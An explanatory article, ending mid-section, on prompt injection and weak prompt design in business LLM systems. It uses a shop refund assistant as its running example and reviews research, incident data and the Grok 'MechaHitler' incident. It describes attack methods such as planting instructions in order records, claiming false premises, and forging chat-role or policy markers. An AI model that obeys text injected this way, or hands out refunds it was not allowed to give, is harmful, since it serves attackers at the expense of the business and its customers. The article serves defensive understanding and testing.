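# Prompt manipulation and weak prompt design in business LLM systems, and how prompts are tested against it

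## What a business LLM application sends to its model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a given text continues. Businesses use LLMs to answer customers, screen job applications and summarise contracts, and increasingly to take actions such as sending emails, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Most of these businesses write instructions for a model in ordinary language rather than training one themselves. Each time their software calls the model, it combines those instructions with text from customers, documents and other systems.

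Prompt injection is possible because the application joins the developer's instructions with other text in one prompt. Somebody who controls part of that text can add words that make the model act against the instructions. Vague instructions and careless prompt assembly make the attack easier, so the way a company writes, tests and maintains its prompts is partly a security matter.

### How the software assembles a request

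Developers use the word "prompt" more broadly than most people do, to mean all the text a model receives for one response. The line the user types into the chat box is often the smallest part of it. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, normally come first. The software also sends the conversation so far, which it must repeat every time because the model keeps no memory between calls. It adds whatever it has looked up, such as help pages, database records and the results of earlier actions.

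The software combines all this using a prompt template, which is fixed text with slots where it inserts values at run time. For example, when a customer writes to an online shop's support assistant about an order, the shop's software fetches the refund policy from the help site and the order record from a database, fills in the template and calls the model. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to issue a refund, which the software then carries out. A simplified template for this assistant might look like the one below, with the slots in curly brackets.

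| Line | Template text | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are the support assistant of an online shop. | Developer |
| 2 | Answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns. | Developer |
| 3 | Give a refund only where the refund policy allows one. | Developer |
| 4 | To give a refund, call the refund tool with an order number and an amount. | Developer |
| 5 | Refund policy: {policy_page} | Anyone who can edit the help page |
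| 6 | Order record: {order_record} | The shop's systems, and the customer, who typed the name, address and delivery note |
| 7 | Conversation so far: {history} | The customer and the model |
| 8 | New message: {customer_message} | The customer |
| 9 | Decide whether a refund is due, then write a short reply. | Developer |

Line 8 is the obvious way in for an attacker, but line 6 is easier to overlook. The order record comes from the shop's own database, so it looks like the shop's own text, but the customer could have written anything in the delivery instructions box at checkout. The safety of the policy page depends on who can edit it. If the help site shows readers' comments and the software fetches the whole page, anyone who comments can also add text to the prompt.

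Before the model can process the filled template, software converts it into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. The sequence does not preserve the template's slots, and nothing in it records that line 3 came from the developer and the delivery note from a stranger. Model providers offer separate fields for system, user and tool text and put markers between them, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and careless assembly can let outside text imitate them. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token, one of them is added to the end, and the process repeats until the response is complete. If the response is a refund request, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. One customer question can easily take several calls, each with a longer prompt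 than the last.

Providers want some parts of the prompt to carry more authority than others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, compiles a ranking from several vendors' documents. The platform's system prompt ranks above the developer's instructions, which rank above the end user's message. Retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and tool outputs have no authority. By that ranking, a model should use the contents of lines 5 and 6 as information about the order and never as instructions. Vendors try to train models to follow the ranking, but the format of the prompt doesn't enforce it.

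### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Damianakis and Psounis also define the attack formally. They write the model's input as a context *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the set of data segments, such as documents and tool results. The attacker writes some text *x* and gets it into *u* (direct injection) or into one of the segments of *d* (indirect injection). The attack succeeds if the response meets the attacker's goal and violates either the rules in *s* or what the user wanted in *u*. Because a model's output varies from run to run, success is a probability, and the attacker tries to find the *x* that maximizes it.

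In the shop, a customer who gets a refund outside the policy by claiming in the chat that a manager has already approved an exception has carried out a direct injection. An indirect injection arrives through the policy page or the order record, and this route defines it, whoever the writer is. The writer is usually a third party who never talks to the assistant, and the person at the keyboard may be the victim. But the same customer could also carry out an indirect injection by typing an innocent question into the chat and leaving the instruction in the delivery note.

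Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens. No developer can therefore try every possible *x*, and a list of forbidden phrases will not cover them all.

A jailbreak differs from an injection, although the terms are often used together. It is input meant to defeat the model's own safety training, which leads it to refuse requests such as help with a weapon. An early definition in *LLM01*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, equated direct injection with jailbreaking. A Google post from April 2026 still describes direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, keep the terms apart but allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass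 or a goal of injection. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish them more sharply, as overlapping categories, neither of which contains the other. For example, someone who coaxes forbidden content out of a bare model with no system prompt has jailbroken it without overriding any application instruction, while someone who gets a support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection without breaking a safety rule.

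The sharper distinction is the useful one for a business. Refunding forty pounds is harmless in general, and safety training gives a model no reason to refuse it. The refund is wrong only because of line 3 of the shop's template. A model could resist every known jailbreak and still give refunds to anyone with a good story, so the shop can learn very little about its own exposure from a vendor's figures on jailbreak resistance.

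### Why databases can separate commands from data

SQL injection is an older problem of a similar kind. SQL is the language in which software queries databases, and for years programmers commonly made the mistake of pasting whatever a visitor typed into the middle of an SQL command. If the shop's website did this with order numbers, a visitor could type a fragment of SQL instead of a number and so write part of the command, perhaps a part that fetches everybody else's orders. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the software sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the order number separately. The database settles what the command is before it handles the value, so nothing in the value can alter the command.

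A slot in a prompt template works like the old mistake, although it looks much like one of those placeholders. The software pastes the delivery note in among the instructions, and the model gets both as one text.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security staff who know web applications are especially likely to misjudge prompt injection because they assume a proper fix exists. A database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in queries. Inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and this works because the model processes the CV and the recruiter's instructions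 as the same kind of text.

A model might still learn to distinguish instructions from data, even though nobody built that distinction into it. Models learn many distinctions this way, and David C lists training them to put instructions ahead of data as an active line of research. He therefore says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Training produces a tendency that holds for most inputs and fails for some, whereas a parameterised query keeps data separate from instructions for every input.

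How much that matters depends on how often an attacker can try. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their goal. A customer can send a hundred chat messages in an afternoon, and if each were an attack with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the 2% averages over contestants of very different skill.

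David C proposes treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem rather than a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The support assistant fits this description well because it can trigger refunds that the customer can't. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that builders should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

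Practitioners seem to have come round to this view over a few years. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of LLM risks, told the security company ReversingLabs in an interview that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid. He now thinks that assumption was false. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise wrote that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account it peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that the same will happen with generative AI, but without a fix like the parameterised query.

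### How often it happens

If the weakness is this basic, one would expect a long list of victims. The public record doesn't contain one.

On August 3, 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks that many companies use as a checklist. Prompt injection came first, as it has in every edition since 2023. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For this one, ReversingLabs reports, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incidents alone.

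The OWASP document, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the low number of publicly recorded exploits to successful defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the project's leaders call this a "defense effect", and adds that low counts mean the defences are working.

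A low incident count doesn't by itself show that defences are working. The count would also be low if few people were attacking, or if attacks succeeded and nobody reported them. Anyone who takes few incidents as a sign of strong defensive effort, but would have taken many as a sign that the attack is dangerous, needs other evidence. The obvious thing to check is the number of attempts, which should be high if defences are stopping many attacks.

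Two teams have searched the open web for prompt injections. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of one monthly crawl from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches for false alarms. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The sites' own operators had placed about 80% of these. In the full dataset, which also drew on two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Many of the others are meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content or to detect them, and a smaller group is meant to improve somebody's reputation.

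Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of the same public archive, with similar results. Google's researchers found pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants and a small number of attempts to steal data, most of them crude. They saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a low base, which the post doesn't quantify. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security firm Forcepoint found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns either, although they took the reuse of templates across domains as a sign of organised tooling.

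So injections are not widespread, at least on public web pages. Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found work. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages that contained them. The models complied at most 8% of the time, when smaller models were given pages reduced to plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These results give OWASP's explanation some support, since resistance to crude attacks comes partly from the companies that train the models. They give less support to the idea that security teams at ordinary firms are stopping the attacks, because the trials did not include the layers of protection that such a team would add.

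These scans can't settle the question for the shop, because they cover public pages, while its assistant takes in chat messages, order records and one help page. Nobody has published a comparable count for text of that kind. A search for known phrases will also miss an attack in new wording, which a competent attacker would use. Damianakis and Psounis list several working exploits that vendors have confirmed, including EchoLeak, which could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without a click from the victim.

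Incidents are probably also under-reported. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in software that many organisations use. If a customer talks an assistant that a shop built itself into giving a refund, the incident appears in the accounts as a refund, and the shop may never learn that anything went wrong.

The way incidents are classified may hide more injections. Excessive agency, which OWASP moved from sixth place to third in its risk ranking, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools, summarises the entry as applying regardless of why the model misbehaved. A refund triggered by an injection could therefore fit under either excessive agency or injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that many real attacks combine risks in this way, with a poisoned document delivering an injection that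 then misuses a tool. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single label, they will have classified some injections by the damage they caused.

By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record. We would expect this of a failure that needs no attacker, since a model can give a wrong answer on any day and the customer who receives it has every reason to complain publicly. An injection requires someone with a motive, who will keep quiet about it.

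The evidence suggests that serious attempts on the open web are still rare, but the rate inside business applications is unknown. The defence effect may well be real at large companies with valuable targets, but OWASP's incident data doesn't demonstrate it. Comparing the number of attempts with the number of successes would settle the question, and individual companies can collect both. David C advises them to log the model's full input and output and its tool calls, and to watch for calls that fail, since an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. For the shop, a run of rejected refund requests from one account would be more informative than the public statistics.

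## How unclear and conflicting instructions help an attacker

To make the support assistant break a clear rule, an attacker has to get the model to disobey the developer. If the rule is vague, the attacker can instead suggest a convenient reading, which the model can accept while still following the developer's words. Suppose the shop adds a line to its template telling the assistant to be flexible with unhappy customers. A customer who wants a refund outside the policy may then get one just by complaining, without inventing a manager's approval.

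The shop would also struggle to notice the attack, because a generous refund to an unhappy customer arguably breaks no rule in the prompt. To anyone searching the logs for injections, the attacker's message would look like an ordinary complaint.

In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted prompt defects into six groups: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance and efficiency, and maintainability. They worked from research papers and vendors' guidelines and measured nothing themselves, so the taxonomy doesn't show how often each defect occurs. They define a defect relative to a particular model, its settings and the developer's standard for acceptable output, so a line that works with one model can be defective with another.

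Some of the defects they list arise when the prompt is assembled, such as failing to keep developer and user text separate. Five others come from the content or length of the developer's instructions: ambiguous instructions, missing constraints, conflicting instructions, overloaded prompts, and instructions that lose their effect in a long conversation.

### Ambiguity and missing limits

An ambiguous instruction has several readings, while an underspecified one leaves out information the model needs. "Be flexible with unhappy customers" has both faults. Flexibility could mean a softer tone, a longer return window or money, and the instruction doesn't limit the amount or the number of exceptions per order, or define "unhappy". The customer can fill these gaps in the chat. A safer instruction would let the assistant extend the return window by seven days, once per order, and pass every other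 request for an exception to staff.

Refund systems seem to be especially easy to exploit. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), researchers gave customer service agents six kinds of malicious goals, including disclosing personal data and deleting records in bulk. When the goals were stated openly, financial fraud was the only kind that succeeded in any configuration. Optimised attacks raised the success rate for fraud to 95.0% on both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. The researchers think this is because legitimate and illegitimate refunds use the same tool call, so an agent can't tell them apart without checking the policy's exact thresholds. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the differences between kinds of harm and did not test it by rewriting the policy. Safety training may also cover data leaks better than refunds.

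A rule can state its conditions clearly without saying how the model should check whether they are met. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) introduces CRAFT, an automated attacker that reads a company's policy, plans a deception and then chats with the company's agent. In the paper's simulated airline, a customer whose ticket can't be cancelled might claim to have bought insurance, or claim that the airline cancelled the flight, without mentioning the fare type. These false claims satisfy the rule, so the attacker doesn't have to dispute it.

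With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of single attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who made forbidden requests without a strategy. When the researchers removed the component that plans the false premises, the rate fell to 46.6%, so most of the gain came from that component. Line 3 of the shop's template has the same gap. It allows a refund where the policy does, but it does not require the facts to come from the order record. Unless the developer defines what counts as proof, a customer can meet the condition just by saying that a parcel arrived broken.

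In the retail part of the experiment, the rule was a procedure that required the agent to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, and the agent had a tool for doing so. The same attacker and model succeeded in only 2.5% of single attempts. This fits the idea that an exact rule leaves less room for argument, but the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways. Another model, Qwen2.5, still broke the authentication rule in 31.7% of attempts.

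*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how models fill such gaps when nobody is attacking. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances.

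Refund rules are mostly conditional, but a developer who tries the assistant on a few ordinary orders will see polite, well laid-out replies and could easily conclude that it understands the shop's limits too. Even if the assistant correctly guesses a rule that the prompt leaves out, it may stop doing so after the provider updates the model, so a gap in the prompt that was harmless could start to cause harm. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

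One common remedy for ambiguity is to have the model ask a question before it acts. *ASPI* (2026) tested whether this creates a new weakness, using 728 pairs of tasks and attacks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. Agents became more vulnerable to injection when they stopped to seek clarification, mainly because of the channel that carried the answer back to them. Defences adapted to this situation reduced the effect but did not remove it. If the shop's assistant asks an unhappy customer what would put things right, it invites the customer to write the missing rule. Asking a member of staff avoids this problem.

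### Conflicts and overload

Suppose the shop also tells the assistant to resolve every complaint before the chat ends. When a complaint falls outside the refund policy, the assistant can't obey both this instruction and line 3. Tian and colleagues describe the result of such conflicts as unpredictable, as the model may favour one instruction or give a muddled response that tries to satisfy both. A customer who is refused can therefore start another chat and may get a different answer. They can also push the assistant towards the result they want by insisting that the complaint is still unresolved.

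Professionally written prompts can also contain such conflicts. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents, assistants that write and change software. The longest, for Anthropic's Claude Code, had 1,490 lines. Mason divided it into 56 blocks and found 21 places where they interfered with one another, including four direct contradictions. For example, one part told the model always to use a to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code changes told it never to. In 13 other places the prompt repeated a rule in slightly different words. These copies agreed, but an editor who changes one and misses the rest will create a new contradiction. Ordinary software often stops with an error when its parts don't fit together, whereas the model picks an interpretation and continues.

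Mason studied the text and ran no attacks, and he points out that a prompt can contradict itself and still resist injection. A contradiction helps an outsider only if they can influence which instruction the model follows and would gain from one of the outcomes. Conflicting instructions about a to-do list, for example, give an outsider nothing to gain. A review of the shop's prompt should therefore start with the lines about money and customer records.

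Developers can settle a conflict by stating which source takes priority, which sometimes works very well. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers gave coding agents instruction files that no longer matched the code. Claude Code followed the existing code in only 7.5% of its choices, and OpenAI's Codex CLI in 0.8%. Adding one sentence that stated the priority raised these figures to 94.4% and 88.3%. Without that sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of them.

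Nobody in that experiment was trying to make the agents ignore the sentence. Nakash and colleagues told their customer service agents that the policy outranked the user's requests and marked off the policy text with tags, but these measures gave little protection. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose. Still, a sentence that settles an accidental conflict may not settle one that a customer is actively exploiting.

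A developer might respond to these problems by writing down every rule they can think of, which overloads the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also followed others less often without any obvious conflict. At 85%, a reply breaks about three of the 19 rules on average. If the shop's prompt combines its refund rule with rules about greetings, tone and product names, a customer who keeps trying may eventually get a reply that breaks the refund rule.

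Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state, which shortened the prompts by 41% to 45% and raised average accuracy by 3.8%. The shop could drop formatting rules that its model follows anyway. It should be more cautious about dropping a refund limit, even if the model already follows it, because unstated requirements are more likely to fail after an update. The models in the overload test date from 2024, and Tian and colleagues expect the importance of each defect to change as models get better at following instructions.

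### Rules lost in long conversations

A rule can drop out of a long conversation. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in, and if the software cuts the oldest text to stay within that limit, the developer's instructions may be removed first. A rule that stays in the prompt can also lose influence as more text is added after it. A customer can make either more likely by keeping the chat going or pasting in long messages. In the shop's template, the refund rule is on line 3, above a history that grows with every exchange.

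Nakash and colleagues let their simulated customers talk to the agents for up to 30 turns. They noticed that an agent that had rejected a false premise often accepted it when the attacker brought it up again. Repeating the policy before each of the agent's replies reduced attack success, and repeating only the parts relevant to the customer's request reduced it further. But the benefit shrank as the attacker made more attempts. Given four tries at a task, CRAFT succeeded more than 80% of the time even against the best of these defences.

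The benefit of reminders fits the idea that rules fade but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not compare short conversations with long ones. A reminder might work simply by adding emphasis. For the shorter reminder, a second model also picked out the relevant rules, which the agent would otherwise have had to do itself. The shop can easily test the idea by repeating line 3 after the customer's message, next to line 9.

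### The Grok incident of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies on the social network X when somebody tags it in a post. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated software that the bot depended on. The language model stayed the same, but the update accidentally added old, withdrawn instructions to the prompt. Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without provocation, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on the afternoon of July 8.

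xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing part of a prompt to see what changes. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), they traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

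The line about tone offers the clearest security lesson. Its writer probably wanted replies that suited the conversation, and it would pass most reviews. But strangers write the posts, so the line let them set the bot's tone. In a hostile thread, the instruction called for a hostile reply, and nobody had to override the developer to get one. xAI reported that the lines made Grok reinforce users' leanings, including hate speech in the same thread, and put consistency with earlier posts ahead of refusing an unsavoury request. Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". A support assistant told to mirror the customer's tone would have the same defect, though the results would be less extreme.

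The incident also involved conflicting instructions. xAI said that in some circumstances the old lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to give an engaging reply. Grok's developers had not decided whether engagement or those values took priority, and may not have known that the prompt contained both.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete, because the company had also changed Grok's current instructions a few days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the July 4 weekend it had told the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described another change, which told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI's statement gave no figures for the ablations. Removing a line shows what it does in the presence of the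 rest of the prompt, so if the weekend's changes were still there, the outburst may have needed both the old lines and the new ones. The incident is good evidence that a few lines can transform a bot's behaviour, and weaker evidence about exactly which lines did it.

### What real system prompts contain

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, September 2026) gives some idea of how common conflicting instructions are. The researchers searched 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, taken from four public collections. In 286 prompts (70%), they found language asking for both brevity and thoroughness. They also found 85 that told the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them, and 15 that combined safety rules with language about unrestricted content.

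The counted files are worth checking, but they may not contain contradictions, because the search matched patterns anywhere in a file. For example, a prompt can sensibly ask for short chat replies and thorough research reports. Even a real conflict between brevity and thoroughness would give an attacker little to exploit. The 85 files with mixed instructions about asking questions are more interesting, because an agent that is unsure whether to ask may instead act on what a customer says.

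Patsakis and colleagues also sorted the text by purpose. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures and 5.4% with safety policy. Only about 0.2% set an injection boundary, a rule that the model should treat outside material as data and not as instructions. In a chat assistant's prompt of average length (5,630 words), that would be about eleven words. The true share may be somewhat higher, because their program gave each paragraph only one label and would have missed a boundary rule inside a paragraph about tools. In an automated check of 48 passages, 35 of the labels were right.

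The researchers looked for defensive wording in a subset of 95 prompts, the longest of each type from each vendor. They found at least one defensive technique at 35 of the 62 vendors. For 20 of these, the only technique was an instruction not to disclose the prompt, which doesn't stop a customer from persuading the assistant to give a refund. Seven vendors combined three or more techniques. The others may protect their products in code, which wouldn't appear in the prompts.

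Most of the prompts are leaks or reconstructions and may be incomplete or altered. Vendors had published only 31 of the 407, all from Anthropic. Relying only on published prompts would also be misleading. For five Claude models, the researchers had both versions, and the leaked ones averaged about 20,200 words, compared with 3,100 for the published ones. Most of the extra text was about tools.

The published prompts have reliable dates, and they show how much maintenance prompts need. Anthropic added or removed about 1,300 words on average between one release of the Claude Sonnet prompt and the next. Each revision could leave an outdated line in place or contradict a rule elsewhere. Patsakis and colleagues do not determine whether the differences between prompts change how the products behave.

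### Does better wording lower the success rate?

There is strong evidence that a system prompt's wording changes how often attacks succeed, but only weak evidence that repairing a particular defect makes prompt injection succeed less often. None of these studies tested this directly by repairing one fault, such as the missing refund limit, leaving the rest of the prompt alone and running the same injections against both versions.

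The cleanest comparison of whole system prompts is a study of jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) gave one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts and changed nothing else. Across the same 2,622 test prompts, the jailbreak success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Chance would shift a rate measured on that many prompts by only about two percentage points, so the wording of the system prompt must account for nearly all of the range. But the researchers did not identify which features of the wording mattered. Larger models may react differently, and resistance to jailbreaks is a poor guide to whether a model will enforce a refund policy.

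Comparisons between kinds of business are harder to interpret. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) ran 100 scripted attempts to win unauthorised concessions from support agents in ten service domains, using five models. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, but the rules, situations and customer demands all differed between domains, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

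In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) studied a setting closer to business use. He had 11 models decide whether to let through 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of instructions. On average, a prompt that put security first let through 7% of the phishing emails, and one that put efficiency first let through 55%. For GPT-4o-mini, the share ranged from under 1% to 97%. These runs also varied the wording of the request that accompanied each email, so Litvak separated the effects of the system prompt and the request on two Gemini models. With a neutral request, changing only the system prompt from neutral to security-minded raised the share of phishing caught from 52.8% to 98.5% on one model and from 45.1% to 97.8% on the other.

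Phishing emails try to fool a reader rather than override a model's instructions, so this is evidence about a model's judgement more than about its resistance to injection. The security-first prompt improved results, but it also blocked an average of 57% of legitimate emails. A shop's assistant that refused valid refund claims at that rate would not be considered secure.

Litvak then replaced general caution with a precise test, telling the models to check whether the sender's web domain matched the domain of the links in the email. GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate emails. But when attackers registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link, the share it caught fell to 30.1%, because the model applied the rule correctly and these emails passed. Some models that had done well with general instructions also got worse with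 the precise ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from catching 94.6% to 75.4%.

A precise rule is therefore only as reliable as the fact it depends on. If the shop allows a refund whenever the customer quotes a return tracking number, a dishonest customer can quote one without returning anything. The instruction should tell the assistant to check the courier's record, which the customer can't change.

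## How templates let outside text pass as instructions

Even a precise refund rule appears in the same prompt as text from strangers. If that text looks like part of the developer's instructions, the model may follow it as if the developer had written it. The software that fills the template affects how easily this happens, since it can alter the characters an attacker needs or leave them unchanged.

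### How a template engine fills a slot

Many developers fill their templates with a template engine, a program that web developers have long used to build pages. When the engine reaches the slot for the shop's order record, it looks up the name, address and delivery note and inserts them.

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building LLM applications, supports Handlebars, a widely used template engine. A developer can mark a Handlebars slot with two or three curly brackets on each side of its name. With two, the engine escapes the value, replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, with harmless codes. With three, it inserts the value unchanged. The documentation presents the escaped slot as the safe default, which is right for web pages. Without escaping, a customer could type code into the delivery note, and the browser of any employee who viewed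 the order might run it.

Escaping changes angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs, but not colons, square brackets, hash signs or line breaks. That works for a browser, which follows fixed rules about what counts as code. A language model has no such rules, so it may treat anything that looks like a boundary as one. The shop's template separates its parts with labels and colons. A customer could start a new line in the delivery note, copy the label that introduces the refund policy and write more generous terms after it. Escaping would not stop the false policy from reaching the model alongside the real one.

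### How chat formats mark roles

Chat software uses a chat format to show the model where each message ends and who sent it. For each message, the software writes an opening marker, the sender's role (system, user, assistant or tool), the message and a closing marker. OpenAI's ChatML format and the format of Meta's Llama 3 models build their markers from angle brackets. Llama 2's format used both angle and square brackets. Developers who write their own formats often use Markdown headings, which begin with hash signs, or a speaker's name followed by a colon.

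An attacker can imitate a higher-ranking turn by including the same markers in the data. The text closes the message it sits in, opens a new one under the system or user role, and then gives an instruction. Damianakis and Psounis call this structural spoofing, one of the six classes in their survey. Telling a model to ignore its instructions works only if the model disregards the ranking of sources, but a forged turn can succeed even when the model follows the ranking, because the model mistakes the attacker's text for a system or user message.

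### The Handlebars experiment

*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, June 2026) tested whether the choice between an escaped and a raw slot affects these attacks. It used 16 scenarios based on business tasks such as customer support, email triage and code review. In each scenario, the trusted text gave the model a task and a secret it must never reveal, and the attacker controlled one slot. The attacker tried either to make the model abandon its task and print a chosen string (a takeover) or to make it reveal the secret.

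Rashidi tested seven families of markers, including a control with none, and used the same markers to frame the developer's text and to forge the attacker's turn. Combining the seven families with two kinds of slot, two goals and 16 scenarios gave 448 attacks, and 32 runs without an attack brought the total to 480. Four models each completed the full set three times, for 5,760 trials at a total cost of $1.63. None of the attack-free runs produced the chosen string or the secret, so the successes were due to the attacks.

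Whether a marker survives escaping depends only on its characters, so Rashidi could identify the surviving markers before calling a model. The table compares marker survival with the takeover rates for GPT-4o mini.

| Marker family | Marker types that survive escaping | Takeovers, raw slot | Takeovers, escaped slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
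| Speaker's name and colon | All | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | A third | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | None | 94% | 75% |
| All seven | | 68% | 54% |

Almost all of the overall drop from 68% to 54% comes from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and XML families. For Markdown headings and colons, the attacker's text is identical in both kinds of slot, so escaping can't help.

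In the control, an instruction with no markers took over GPT-4o mini in 88% of trials, and most kinds of forged turn did no better, which makes the forged turns look less important. Forged turns with ChatML markers succeeded in only 15% of trials. Rashidi attributes this to the model not accepting ChatML markers inside a message as genuine. But the developer's text was also wrapped in ChatML markers, which may have helped the model recognise the real instructions. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because both sets of markers changed together.

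The model mattered far more than whether the slot was raw or escaped. Escaping lowered takeovers from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 0% with either slot and never revealed the secret. GPT-4.1 mini revealed it in 35% of trials with a raw slot and 29% with an escaped one, a difference that could be due to chance. Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-4.1 mini did worse than the older GPT-4o mini on both goals, so a business choosing a model would learn more from running its own attacks than from comparing release dates.

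These results don't transfer easily to current products. The models were small and mostly old. More importantly, Rashidi sent the filled template as one user message and put only a generic sentence in the system field, so the developer's instructions had the same official rank as the attacker's. Some applications also send their templates this way, but one that keeps the roles separate gives the model more information for telling the developer's instructions from the attacker's.

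The zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 also needs some caution because the attacks were fixed in advance. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) used a program to search for attacks that would make the same model mark a worthless answer to a maths problem as correct. With everything in one user message, the attacks succeeded 43% of the time on average. Getting the model to approve an answer may be easier than taking it over, so the figures don't conflict, but the zero doesn't mean that the model resists manipulation in general.

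### When a forged marker becomes a real one

Model makers reserve a token for each marker, which is a stronger protection than escaping. Only the software that builds the prompt is supposed to be able to insert that token. If a customer types the same characters, the software should split them into several ordinary tokens, so the model doesn't receive a real marker.

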